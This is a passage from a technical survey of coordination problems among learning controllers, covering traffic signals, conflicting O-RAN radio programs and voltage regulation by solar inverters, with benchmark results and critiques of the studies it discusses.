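The most common remedy for non-stationarity is centralised training with decentralised execution. It is often used with actor-critic methods, in which each controller has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. During centralised training, the critic receives information from all the junctions, while each actor receives only what its own junction can observe. If the critic's input shows a column of cars approaching junction 1, the critic can predict the queue that follows, so training does not penalise junction 1's action for it. After training, the operator can discard the critic, so the junctions do not need a central computer to run.

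This makes the feedback more accurate, but the policies still change during training, and the agents may still not reach the best equilibrium. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran the climbing game in episodes of 25 rounds. Two kinds of independent learner scored 175 out of a possible 275, or 7 per round. Adding a central critic to one of them did not change its score.

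The training also needs data from every junction in one place, which in practice means a simulator. Centralising the decisions as well quickly becomes impossible as the network grows, because 25 junctions with five phases each have 5²⁵ combinations, or about 300,000 trillion.

Another remedy is to include the neighbours' policies in each junction's input. In the formula for P₁, the problem was that π₂ changed without any change in junction 1's input. If π₂ is part of that input, the same input again leads to the same probabilities. Chu and colleagues send each junction the action probabilities its neighbours used one step earlier, on the grounds that traffic changes little in five seconds. The remedy is only partial because the input still leaves out the policies of junctions further away. The messages must also continue after training, since the policies depend on them, so a slow or broken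 link becomes a new source of error.

Chu and colleagues also discount distant effects. Each junction learns from its own reward in full, 75% of the reward of junctions one step away, 56% at two steps, and so on. This makes the effects of its own actions easier to detect, because most of what happens across town has other causes. But the discount also applies to harm that the junction does cause. On a five-by-five grid, a jam in one corner counts for only 10% of its full weight in the reward for the junction in the opposite corner. Raising the discount factor from 0.75 to one would count such harm in full but bring back the noise from the whole network, and at zero each junction would learn only from its own reward.

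Junctions can also share one policy through updates, which is the arrangement in the later case of base stations.

### The 2019 experiments

Chu and colleagues tested the last two remedies together in SUMO, a program that simulates individual vehicles. They used a synthetic grid of 25 junctions and a model of part of Monaco with 30 signals. Each signal chose a phase every five seconds, with two seconds of yellow after a change. On the grid, each signal received the number of approaching cars within 50 metres and the waiting time of the first car in each lane. The reward penalised queues and waiting. Traffic changed direction and volume during each simulated hour, and the signals trained for about 1,400 such hours.

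The comparison included independent actor-critic signals, which received their neighbours' traffic readings but had neither remedy. It also included two versions of independent Q-learning and a non-learning greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching cars. On the grid, the average reward over ten test runs was −414 with both remedies, −845 for independent actor-critic signals and −972 for the greedy rule. Q-learning with a simple linear model scored −1,409, although it had looked as good as the best method during training. Q-learning with a neural network failed to learn anything useful.

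The Monaco results were less flattering to learning in general:

| Controller in Monaco | Average queue (vehicles) | Delay per junction (seconds) | Delay per trip (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic with both remedies | 0.29 | 23.5 | 114 |
| Greedy rule | 0.51 | 65.5 | 144 |
| Independent actor-critic | 0.52 | 60.7 | 165 |
| Independent Q-learning, linear | 1.19 | 100.3 | 207 |
| Independent Q-learning, neural network | 1.57 | 127.0 | 360 |

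The greedy rule resulted in less total trip delay than any of the independent learners. Chu and colleagues suggest that the learners at upstream junctions let through as many cars as they could and together jammed the centre. The greedy rule may have failed in the same way, so the problem is a lack of coordination, which learning alone did not fix.

The experiments do not show which of the two remedies mattered more, because the main comparison applied both at once. They also omit the adaptive systems that cities already use. SCOOT and SCATS, which Chu and colleagues say are installed in hundreds of cities, adjust signal timing to measured traffic without reinforcement learning, and would have been a harder test than the greedy rule. Chu and colleagues urged caution before using such methods on real streets.

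A more recent study on the Monaco network also shows why the baseline matters. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) trains signals for unfavourable traffic patterns as well as average ones. Its robust controllers sometimes more than doubled vehicle speeds compared with the standard learned controller, but the paper attributes this largely to the standard controller performing poorly, because it had difficulty learning one policy for several kinds of traffic.

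### Moving policies out of the training simulator

A policy trained in a simulator may face different traffic on the street. Researchers usually test how well it adapts by training it in one simulator and treating a second as the real world. This is cheap and safe, but it tests only the differences they thought to include.

In *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) trained traffic signals in one simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO, with cars that accelerated and braked as if on wet or icy roads. On a row of three junctions, the average trip took 121 seconds in training, 310 in simulated rain and 473 in simulated snow.

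Their remedy corrects the training simulator to make training more realistic. One model learns to predict an action's result in the target environment. Another finds the action that would produce the same result in the training simulator, and the simulator carries out that action instead. With several junctions, each junction's correction assumes that its neighbours' actions stay the same. If the program corrects a neighbour at the same time, both corrections become invalid, and the error can spread along the row. Turnau and colleagues call this cascading invalidation. It resembles non-stationarity, but it arises from the correction method itself.

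They avoid it by correcting neighbouring junctions alternately or at random, much as staggered updates stabilised the two routes. In simulated rain on the three junctions, the average trip took 298 seconds when each action had an 80% chance of being corrected, and 261 seconds when it had a 20% chance. Across the two road networks and two kinds of weather, their recommended random setting closed only about 5% to 25% of the difference in travel time between the simulators.

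In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) separate the causes of such gaps. They modelled ten networks in the United States, Germany and China, with one to 16 signals, and adjusted two simulators until a policy gave similar results in both. Then they introduced one problem at a time and tested 18 remedies. Every type of problem worsened performance, but the size of the loss did not predict how easily a remedy could recover it.

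Delays in carrying out decisions did the most damage. The signals made a decision every ten seconds, but the chosen phase took effect 20 to 60 seconds later. Training with the delay helped little. Methods that predicted traffic at the time the light would change recovered most of the lost performance, even when the delay was up to three times as long as they assumed. For a city, this suggests measuring the delay between a decision and the light change before worrying about subtler differences, though the result comes from simulators.

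To study broken sensors, Al Rafi and colleagues switched off each lane's detector for the whole test with a probability between 5% and 70%. Typical losses were smaller than with noisy sensors or short detection zones. But for one of the two controllers they tested, even the best remedy tended to make traffic worse than leaving the policy unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The result is still a good reason to test a robust version against the original before installing it. Average travel time across a network doesn't show how far the effects of one broken detector spread to its neighbours.

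Other work on sensor failure often covers only one junction. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Rodrigues and Azevedo made a single intersection more resilient by using historical traffic patterns and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned signal reduced delay by 11–31% compared with an optimised signal that responds to detectors. Training on several traffic patterns helped it cope with unfamiliar ones, but the study leaves sensor failure and neighbouring junctions to future work.

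### Old and new signals side by side

A city is unlikely to replace all its signals at once, so learned signals will probably work beside conventional ones for years. Studies of this arrangement are hard to find, but the formula for P₁ gives some guidance. A neighbour that runs a fixed timetable has a fixed policy, so it does not make the learner's environment non-stationary. Neither does a neighbour that responds to detectors by a fixed rule, provided the learner can observe the rule's inputs. A signal may therefore learn more easily beside conventional signals than beside other learners.

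A signal trained beside a fixed-time neighbour learns a policy suited to cars arriving at regular intervals, and that policy may work badly once the neighbour is replaced by a signal that learns. A policy trained in a simulated city where every signal learns may likewise work badly if the next junction still runs on a timer. Testing only the finished network would miss both cases, so the operator would also have to simulate each stage of replacing the timers.

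A conventional method and a learned one can also share control of one junction. In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), a conventional coordination layer determines which phases are currently acceptable, and a learned policy selects among them. This limits how far a bad policy can disturb neighbouring junctions, but also rules out any good solution the coordination layer does not allow. Al Rafi and colleagues found support for such filters in simulations that enforced the phase-change rules American signal controllers follow. Blocking illegal choices improved every method they tried it with.

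### What has run on real roads

Simulating with real traffic counts is a first step towards testing learned signals on the street. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) simulated one junction in Kuwait using hourly counts from the Interior Ministry's road sensors. The study varied the traffic volume by 15% in either direction and tested the signal on weekend traffic after training it on weekdays, which gives indirect evidence of how well it would work on the street. Several other settings were standard defaults, and a field test would need the traffic authority's approval. Al Rafi and colleagues also cite work that connects learned policies to commercial signal controllers but still simulates the traffic, so it tests the equipment without showing how real drivers would behave.

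The clearest example on a public road involves speed limits rather than traffic lights. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of 67 controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, and presents it as the first field deployment of its kind. By April 2024, the controllers had made about 10 million decisions affecting 8 million trips. A filter removed speed limits that the road authorities' rules did not allow, and further safety guards could override the learned policy.

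The policy controlled the signs without intervention for up to 98% of the time. The guards were therefore active at least about 2% of the time, which made them part of normal operation and not just an emergency measure. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far real traffic differed from the simulation and concluded that the policy could tolerate the difference.

This is good evidence that policies trained together in a simulator can run on a real road within strict limits, but weaker evidence about learning on the road, because the team trained the controllers before installing them. If the operator later retrained only some of the 67 controllers, the others would still have policies suited to their neighbours' old behaviour.

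## Control programs in an open radio network

In an open radio network, several programs can control the same cell, and two of them can set the same parameter. The programs may also come from companies that have never tested their products together. Traffic signals also affect each other, through the cars they release, but each junction has only one controller.

### How several programs come to control one cell

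A traditional base station is a closed package from one supplier. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of suppliers, operators and academic partners, writes specifications that divide the base station into parts with standard interfaces. A radio unit sends and receives the signal, a distributed unit does the time-critical processing, and a central unit handles slower tasks such as managing connections. Two controllers sit above these parts, one for the faster programs (xApps) and one for the slower ones (rApps).

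An xApp receives measurements such as throughput and load from the base station and sends back commands, for instance to change the transmission power. Because the interface is standard, the xApp and the base station can come from different suppliers.

The alliance requires each model to go through offline training and validation before it enters the catalogue from which operators choose (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, 2025). This keeps out programs that work badly on their own, but it gives much less protection against bad combinations, since it is hard to predict which programs an operator will run at the same time.

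### Three kinds of conflict

The alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict. The examples come from Cinemre and colleagues.

- In a **direct conflict**, two programs set the same parameter to different values. One might raise a cell's transmission power to reach users at its edge, while another lowers it to reduce interference with neighbouring cells.
- In an **indirect conflict**, the programs set different parameters, but these affect the same result in a way that engineers can observe. For example, one program changes the signal offset that decides when phones move to the next cell, and another tilts the antenna. Both shift the boundary of the cell.
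- In an **implicit conflict**, the programs set different parameters for different purposes, and the connection between them is hidden. An energy-saving program might switch off radio units while another program tries to secure capacity for users who need a lot of bandwidth.

Researchers distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts in slightly different ways. If the distinction depends on whether anyone can observe the connection, an implicit conflict becomes indirect once somebody discovers how it works. Only direct conflicts are easy to find without running the programs, by comparing the lists of parameters they control.

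### PACIFISTA: testing each program alone

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for all three kinds of conflict before deployment. It first runs each program alone in a sandbox, which can be an emulator, a simulated copy of the network or an isolated test section. The system records how the program sets its parameters and how the network performs. It repeats the test under different conditions, such as more users or heavier traffic, because two programs that conflict in a busy cell may work well together in a quiet one.

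The result is a statistical profile of the program. For each parameter and performance measure, the profile gives the share of time the value was at or below any given level. The team collected at least 3,000 samples per program for each type of traffic. In a check on one program, a profile from 3,000 samples was almost the same as one from more than 60,000.

PACIFISTA then uses two graphs to find possible conflicts. One graph links parameters that affect each other. For instance, switching off a base station also sets its transmission power to zero. The other links parameters to the performance measures they affect, such as throughput. The system connects each program to the parameters it controls in the graphs. If two programs control the same parameter, the conflict is direct. If they control different parameters, PACIFISTA looks for a link from one parameter to the other, or from both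 to the same performance measure. It can find such a conflict only if the graph contains the link, so someone has to know about it already or infer it from data.

### Scoring a conflict and deciding what to run

The graphs show that a conflict is possible, but they don't show how serious it is. For that, PACIFISTA measures the distance between two programs' profiles. Let F₁(x) be the share of the time for which a value is at most x under program 1, and F₂(x) the same share under program 2. The system uses two distances:

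Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

area distance = √( (1/L) × ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx )

Here L is the length of the range of x. Both distances lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a base station has 50 resource blocks, the units in which it shares out its spectrum. One program always gives broadband users 10 blocks, a second 20, and a third 45. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the first program and either of the others is 1, because the profiles do not overlap. This distance shows that the programs conflict, but not by how much. With L = 50, the area distance is √(10/50), or 0.45, between the first and second programs, and √(35/50), or 0.84, between the first and third.

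The severity score averages the distances for the performance measures that matter to the operator, who can give some of them more weight. In one of the team's comparisons, the area distance was 0.78 for the length of the queue of waiting data and 0.41 for throughput, which gave a severity of 0.59. The score leaves out the parameters themselves because a large difference in them may be harmless. For example, the same two programs gave low-latency traffic very different numbers of blocks, but this traffic was so light that its queue stayed short under both.

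The operator sets a tolerance between 0 and 1 and ranks the programs by importance to decide what to run. PACIFISTA first accepts every program that has no conflicts. It then goes through the others in order of importance and accepts each one only if its severity score with every program already accepted is within the tolerance. With the paper's five simple test programs, a tolerance of 0.25 allowed the first to run only with the second. A tolerance of 0.5 allowed the first four to run together but still excluded the fifth.

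### What happened when the programs ran together

The team tested PACIFISTA on Colosseum, an emulator that connects software-controlled radios through artificial radio conditions. The test used one base station and six devices within 50 metres of it, in conditions modelled on part of Rome. The programs divided 50 resource blocks among broadband, low-latency and machine-to-machine traffic.

In the introductory example, one program favoured throughput and the other saved energy. When each ran alone, the throughput program achieved a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy-saving program allocated only about 5 of the 50 blocks to broadband. When both ran, throughput was about 50% lower than with the throughput program alone, and the cell used more blocks than with the energy-saving program alone, so neither program achieved its goal.

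Programs with similar goals also interfered with each other. When the team added a program whose allocations were close to those of the first, broadband traffic received 8.6% fewer blocks and its throughput fell by 16%. When the added program's allocations were very different, broadband traffic received 26% fewer blocks and its throughput fell by 32%, which the abstract gives as "up to 30%". The paper says this was the same pair of programs as in the introductory example, where the loss was 50%, but does not explain the difference. Both figures are therefore better read as signs of a substantial loss than as precise estimates.

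The same conflict could benefit other traffic. When the two similar programs ran together, low-latency traffic received 51% more blocks and its queue shrank by 84%. Whether an operator should tolerate a conflict therefore depends partly on which customers it affects.

The allocation also oscillated. In an eight-minute test, the team kept one program running and changed its partner every two minutes. The number of blocks swung more widely when the two programs' usual allocations were further apart.

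These swings occur because the base station applies whichever command arrived last. If one program keeps requesting 40 blocks and the other 10, the allocation jumps between 40 and 10 even if neither program reacts to anything. If the cell spends equal time at each setting, its average allocation is 25 blocks, although it never operates at that level. In the network with two routes, by contrast, users overshot because they all reacted to the same congestion, and weaker reactions restored the balance.

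The programs behind all these figures each drew a new allocation at random around a fixed average every 250 milliseconds, without learning or reacting. The results show what happens when two programs keep overwriting each other, but learned programs could behave better or worse. For example, a real throughput program might release blocks when demand is low. The team also profiled three programs trained by reinforcement learning, which shared a goal but controlled different settings. Their separate profiles were fairly similar, but the paper does not report how the network performed when they ran together.

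### Predicting a pair from separate tests

PACIFISTA's severity score measures how much the network under one program differs from the network under another, so it can miss harm that the programs do together. Suppose one program saves energy by lowering transmission power and another does so by using less spectrum. Each leaves users with just enough throughput when it runs alone. Their throughput profiles match, so a score based on throughput is zero, but together the two savings could leave users with too little. The graph would record a possible conflict, but both programs would still be allowed to run because the score is zero.

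Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, try to predict the joint result itself. They start from the fact that the last command wins, so a program that sends commands more often controls the setting for more of the time. If program 1 acts every τ₁ seconds and program 2 every τ₂ seconds, the weight of program 1 is

w₁ = (1/τ₁) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂)

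and the weight of program 2 is 1 − w₁. The predicted profile is the weighted average of the two separate profiles.

For example, if an energy-saving program acts every 2 seconds and a throughput program every 10 seconds, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. If the energy-saving program alone keeps the allocation at or below 10 blocks 90% of the time, and the throughput program alone never does, the predicted figure for both together is 5/6 × 90%, or 75%.

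Timing also explains why the same two programs may oscillate in one installation and not in another. If both act once a second, the setting can swing back and forth, but if one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the faster one almost always determines the setting. When two programs act at the same rate but one always sends its command just after the other, the earlier command has almost no effect. The weights then have to reflect how long each command stays in force.

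The team tested the method on Colosseum with one base station, three devices and two programs that added or removed three blocks at a time. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the predicted and measured profiles for broadband traffic, where 0 means a perfect prediction.

| Time between commands | Resource blocks | Throughput | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
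| Energy saving 2 s, throughput 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Energy saving 10 s, throughput 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The throughput predictions were close. The queue predictions look less convincing because the separate profiles were only 0.13 apart. A weighted average lies between the two profiles, so an error above 0.13 means the joint result lay partly outside that range. Either the programs together affected the queue in a way that neither did alone, or the queue varies considerably from run to run. Measured by area distance, the errors were much smaller, at most 0.03 for throughput and the queue.

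The largest error, 0.45, is easier to explain. The formula assumes that a program makes the same decisions whether or not another one is running, but the energy-saving program's decisions changed. It had to leave users enough capacity and reduced the allocation only in small steps, so with the throughput program also running, it rarely reached the low allocations it had reached alone. The assumption is likely to fail for many learned programs too, because they choose actions according to the state of the network, which other programs change. The method also covers only direct conflicts, and Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that it may become less accurate when programs react strongly to each other.

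### What separate tests cannot reveal

Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *ZODIAC*, prove that more data from separate tests cannot solve this problem completely. They describe how two programs, A and B, change the network from one moment to the next:

next state = f₀ + f_A + f_B + f_AB + noise

Here f₀ is the state that would follow if both programs' settings stayed at their defaults. f_A and f_B are the changes each program causes alone, and f_AB is the extra effect when both act. When either program is tested alone, the other's settings stay at their defaults and f_AB is zero.

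Suppose a queue holds 10 packets by default, 15 when only program A runs and 15 when only program B runs. When both run, it holds 20 if their effects add up, but it might hold 60 if the programs interfere. Testing each program alone gives the same measurements in both cases, so more of these tests would not help to decide between 20 and 60.

ZODIAC therefore has to assume that the interaction has some maximum size. It looks for the conditions under which two programs are most likely to conflict, such as a particular arrangement of users moving in particular directions. It first trains models that imitate the two programs and the network, with several versions of each, because strong disagreement between versions is a sign that a prediction is unreliable. It then trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step, to generate realistic sequences of network states. Finally,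 it steers the diffusion model towards sequences in which the programs conflict and away from those that are unreliable or physically inconsistent. Engineers can replay the resulting conditions in a simulator to check whether a conflict really occurs.

Fang and colleagues tested this in two simulators. The simpler one had three base stations and five users, with one scenario for each kind of conflict. In the implicit scenario, one program assigned users to base stations and the other set the transmission power. Each program stayed within a total power limit when it ran alone, but together they could exceed it. The more realistic simulator had six base stations and ten users, and a load-balancing program conflicted directly with an energy-saving program.

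The table shows how many of each method's 20 top-ranked conditions led to a real conflict in the simulator. The second column gives the result for the better of two established search methods. All the methods, including random search, used the same imitation models and differed only in how they searched for conditions.

| Scenario | ZODIAC | Best established method | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
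| Direct | 91% | 85.5% | 11.5% |
| Indirect | 82.5% | 77.5% | 12% |
| Implicit | 78% | 71% | 7.5% |
| Realistic simulator, direct | 75% | 68.5% | 5.5% |

In this comparison, ZODIAC led the best established method by only 5 to 7 percentage points, although the abstract claims an advantage of over 20%. Each method had five runs, and the results varied enough between runs that part of this lead could be chance. ZODIAC had a clearer lead in ranking conflicts by severity. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.48 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods.

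ZODIAC and the two established methods found real conflicts far more often than random search did, using only data from separate tests. Their success despite the proof is probably due to how the tests define a conflict. In one definition, the programs give different commands for the same user; in another, a base station runs at its lowest power while serving two or more users. Such conflicts depend largely on the programs' choices, which separate tests do reveal. An unexpected physical interaction would be much harder to find. The definitions also do not measure how much the service worsened, so some of the conflicts may have mattered little to users.

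Separate tests still help operators decide which programs to test together. A catalogue of 17 programs contains 136 pairs and more than 130,000 combinations, before counting traffic conditions and timings. An operator could use PACIFISTA to choose suspicious pairs and ZODIAC to choose the conditions, then run those pairs together in a sandbox. PACIFISTA can store the result of a joint test as if the pair were a single program.

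### ACCoRD: a learned arbiter

Some conflicts will still appear only once the network is running. *ACCoRD* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2026) proposes a neural network that resolves them as they occur. A separate component checks the commands that programs send to the controller. When it finds a conflict, the neural network takes in the conflicting commands and data on the cell and its users, such as load, throughput and speed of movement. It then lets each command through, raises its value by one step, lowers it by one step, or rejects it and blocks the sending program for 10 seconds.

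ACCoRD uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing failed radio links, blocked calls, and cases where a phone moves to another cell and quickly back. It takes at most a few milliseconds to make a decision on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for xApps.

Adamczyk and Kliks simulated eight base stations with two programs in indirect conflict. One program adjusted how readily phones move between cells to prevent failed and unnecessary handovers. The other shifted cell boundaries to balance the load. ACCoRD trained for 10,000 simulated seconds, and the evaluation covered 36 random arrangements of users. The table gives the average penalty, a weighted count of failed links, blocked calls and unnecessary handovers. A failed link or a blocked call counts eight times as much as an unnecessary handover.

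| Method | 57 users | 76 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCoRD | 298 | 403 | 550 |
| Priority for the handover program | 292 | 413 | 569 |
| No conflict resolution | 303 | 424 | 583 |
| Priority for the load-balancing program | 330 | 449 | 603 |

With 100 users, the penalty with ACCoRD was about 6% lower than with no conflict resolution and 3% lower than with the better priority rule. With 57 users, the better priority rule did best. ACCoRD's gains with 100 users are modest, and the paper gives only averages for them, so it is hard to tell how consistent they were across the 36 arrangements.

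In one run with 76 users, ACCoRD rejected every conflicting command in nearly 64% of conflicts. It never accepted a conflicting change to the cell boundaries, and it either rejected changes to the handover settings or raised those settings by one step, which makes phones slower to switch cells. Much of its success in that run may therefore have come from blocking the programs' changes. The evaluation did not compare ACCoRD with a simple rule that rejects all conflicting commands, so it's unclear how much the neural network adds. The penalty also leaves out throughput, which could suffer if the arbiter blocks useful changes. Adamczyk and Kliks plan to examine other performance measures and test the method on physical equipment.

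### Weighing the remedies

The safest way to avoid a conflict is not to run the two programs together, but the operator then loses the benefits of one of them. Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that this can be wasteful. When demand is low, a throughput program and an energy-saving program both use few resources, so they may conflict only at busy times.

*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how restrictive conflict avoidance can become. The researchers simulated ten cases in which an operator adds new service targets to a network that is already meeting others, using a catalogue of 17 programs. Their own version of PACIFISTA, with a tolerance of 0.25, met all the accepted targets in six cases but accepted no new ones. With a tolerance of 0.5, it accepted one new target across the ten cases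 and met all the accepted targets in only one case.

Li and colleagues' alternative uses language models to choose programs, check the results and try again. On average, it met all the accepted targets in nine of the ten cases and accepted about 15 of the 29 new targets, six of which were impossible by design. But it had up to ten attempts per case, whereas PACIFISTA had one. Each attempt involved running the chosen programs and measuring the result for two minutes, so customers on a live network would experience the failed attempts.

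The same team also ran a small over-the-air test with one cell and two modems. One program was already limiting a modem's data rate when the system tried to add a limit on how densely the signal carries data. The signal was still above the new limit after three attempts, and the system withdrew the request. The team classed this as an implicit conflict. This is only one example, but it comes from real radio equipment, whereas most evidence on such conflicts comes from simulators and emulators.

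Priority rules are predictable and need little computation, and in light traffic one of them outperformed the learned arbiter. However, the operator has to choose the right program to favour. At every traffic level in the ACCoRD tests, favouring the load-balancing program was worse than doing nothing. The right choice may also change with the time of day or the operator's goals, so a fixed rule needs regular checks.

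Joint training teaches the programs to cooperate before deployment. Cinemre and colleagues review two studies of it and describe it as effective but difficult to apply when the programs come from different suppliers. The suppliers would have to train their products together, and the operator might then run a different combination. The programs also exchange information about their actions, which adds more overhead as their number grows. A related method merges several trained programs into one. This removes the conflict between them, but the operator may have to merge them again when network conditions change.

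Run-time arbitration works with finished programs from any supplier. The arbiter can be learned, like ACCoRD, but some designs instead try each proposed command in a simulated copy of the network first, which takes time and depends on the copy's accuracy. Cinemre and colleagues propose a learned scheduler that switches whole programs on and off according to the situation. In their simulation, with one program for power and one for resource blocks, the total data rate was highest when the scheduler could also choose from a set of simpler programs.

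A learned arbiter also adds another learner to the network. If the arbiter starts rejecting commands it used to accept, it makes the environment non-stationary for any xApp that is still learning, as neighbouring traffic signals do for each other. The arbiter and the xApp could also adapt to each other in unhelpful ways. If the arbiter regularly lowers an xApp's requests by one step, the xApp may learn to request one step more, and the arbiter may then learn to reject the request altogether. Adamczyk and Kliks chose a training method that limits how much the policy changes at once, because several uncoordinated xApps already make the environment unstable. They report no tests with xApps that learn in response to the arbiter.

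An operator can reduce this risk by training the arbiter in a sandbox and freezing it before use. ACCoRD's small set of responses also helps, since none of them can change a requested value by more than one step at a time. But a frozen arbiter has been trained only on a particular set of programs. If a supplier updates one of them, the arbiter's decisions may no longer suit the new version, so the operator would have to test the whole combination again. The operator would also need a simple fallback rule, such as a fixed priority or keeping the current settings, in case the arbiter performs badly.

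## Solar inverters that regulate voltage together

Each solar inverter controls only its own output, but that output changes the voltage that the other inverters on the power line measure and respond to. This differs from two control programs in a radio cell, which can conflict because both set the same parameter.

A feeder is the local line that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Its voltage should usually stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. On winter evenings, customers draw a lot of power, and the voltage drops towards the far end of the line. On summer days, solar panels send power back towards the substation, and the voltage at the far end can rise above this range.

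### How an inverter raises or lowers the voltage

The current in a European power line reverses direction 100 times a second. When it rises and falls in step with the voltage, energy flows steadily one way, and this is active power. An inverter can also shift its current slightly ahead of the voltage or behind it, so that some energy flows out and back again within each cycle. This is reactive power. It does no useful work, but it changes the voltage along the line:

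change in voltage ≈ R × P + X × Q

P and Q are the active and reactive power the inverter sends into the line, and R and X are properties of the line that increase with its length. When an inverter absorbs reactive power, Q is negative and the voltage falls.

Suppose inverter A is halfway along a feeder, inverter B is at the end, and X is 0.01 for each half. If B absorbs one unit of reactive power, that unit flows through both halves, and the voltage falls by 0.01 at A and 0.02 at B. If A absorbs one unit, it flows only through the first half, but B is also supplied through that half, so both inverters measure a fall of 0.01.

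An inverter has less capacity for reactive power when the sun is strong. If S is its rating and P its active power, it can supply or absorb at most √(S² − P²) of reactive power. An inverter rated at its panels' maximum output therefore has no capacity for reactive power in full sun, when the voltage is most likely to be too high. One rated 20% higher can still absorb reactive power equal to 66% of the panels' output.

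The standard way to control this is a fixed rule called droop control. Each inverter measures its own voltage and absorbs more reactive power the further the voltage is above nominal, or supplies more the further it is below. This needs no communication, but as with the two routes, a setting that is safe for one user can be unsafe for several, because together they can overreact. Suppose solar output has raised the voltage to 1.06 times nominal, and each inverter's response cancels 40% of the deviation it measured a moment earlier. One inverter brings the voltage to about 1.04 after a few small swings, and two bring it to about 1.03 after larger ones. Three inverters cancel 120% of the measured deviation, so the voltage goes from 1.06 to 0.99, 1.07, 0.97 and 1.10, and the swings keep growing until the inverters reach their capacity.

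### Voltage control as a learning problem

Droop control does not account for the energy lost in the wires. A central computer can minimise those losses while keeping every voltage within limits, but it needs an accurate model of the network and takes time to calculate. Researchers hoped that controllers that learn would come close to the central solution without the model.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, turned this into a public benchmark. Each inverter is an agent. Every three minutes it receives the measurements from its part of the network and chooses how much of its available reactive power to supply or absorb. All agents receive the same reward:

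reward = −(average voltage penalty over all buses) − 0.1 × (average reactive power used)

The three simulated networks had 33, 141 and 322 buses (connection points), with 6, 22 and 38 agents respectively. The simulations used consumption data from Portugal and solar data from Belgium.

Wang and colleagues trained seven learning algorithms with three forms of the voltage penalty, and a different form worked best on each network. On the smallest network, they compared one of the better algorithms with conventional control at a bus that was hard to regulate. All methods kept the voltage within limits on a summer day and a winter day. The learned controllers lost less energy than droop control but more than the central calculation. On the largest network in winter, however, the learned controllers moved reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased both the losses and the voltage deviation.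 Wang and colleagues concluded that learning did not clearly outperform droop control and was sometimes worse, even though their droop settings may not have been optimal.

Later work treats voltage limits as separate constraints, because a controller can accept violations in exchange for lower losses if the limits are only a penalty in the reward. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) does this on the same benchmark. A common technique weights violations in the training objective and raises that weight for as long as there are too many of them. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) applied this technique to charging stations and reports about 45% fewer voltage violations than the comparison controllers, again in simulation.

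Learned controllers still struggle to outperform simple rules such as droop control. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) simulated a charging hub that supports a feeder. Under mild load, the average voltage was too low for 13 hours without control and for 6 hours with either the learned controller or droop control. When the simulation included the constraints of the car batteries, it was too low for 12 hours with the learned controller and 11 with droop control. Under heavy load, it was too low for 17 hours whatever the method.

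### The 50.2 hertz rule

The clearest real example of inverters endangering a grid together concerns the grid's frequency and involves no learning. The frequency is 50 hertz when generation matches consumption and rises when generation exceeds consumption. It is practically the same across the connected European grid, so every inverter gets the same signal at the same time.

Rules introduced in Germany in 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, according to Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys. The requirement made sense for a single solar system, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power, and solar power was still negligible at the time. By 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

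On a sunny day, the rule could have turned a surplus into a severe shortage. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by the German economics ministry, cites an Ecofys finding that about 9 gigawatts of solar power could disappear abruptly. The European grid's reserve could replace up to 3 gigawatts. Döring puts the worst case at 14 gigawatts. The frequency in Germany had already reached the 50.2 hertz trigger during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, when there was far less solar power to lose.

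A similar problem existed at low frequencies. Wind farms, biomass plants and other small generators with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would have switched off at 49.5 hertz, when the grid was already short of power. If the loss of solar power had pulled the frequency down that far, their disconnection would have made the shortage worse.

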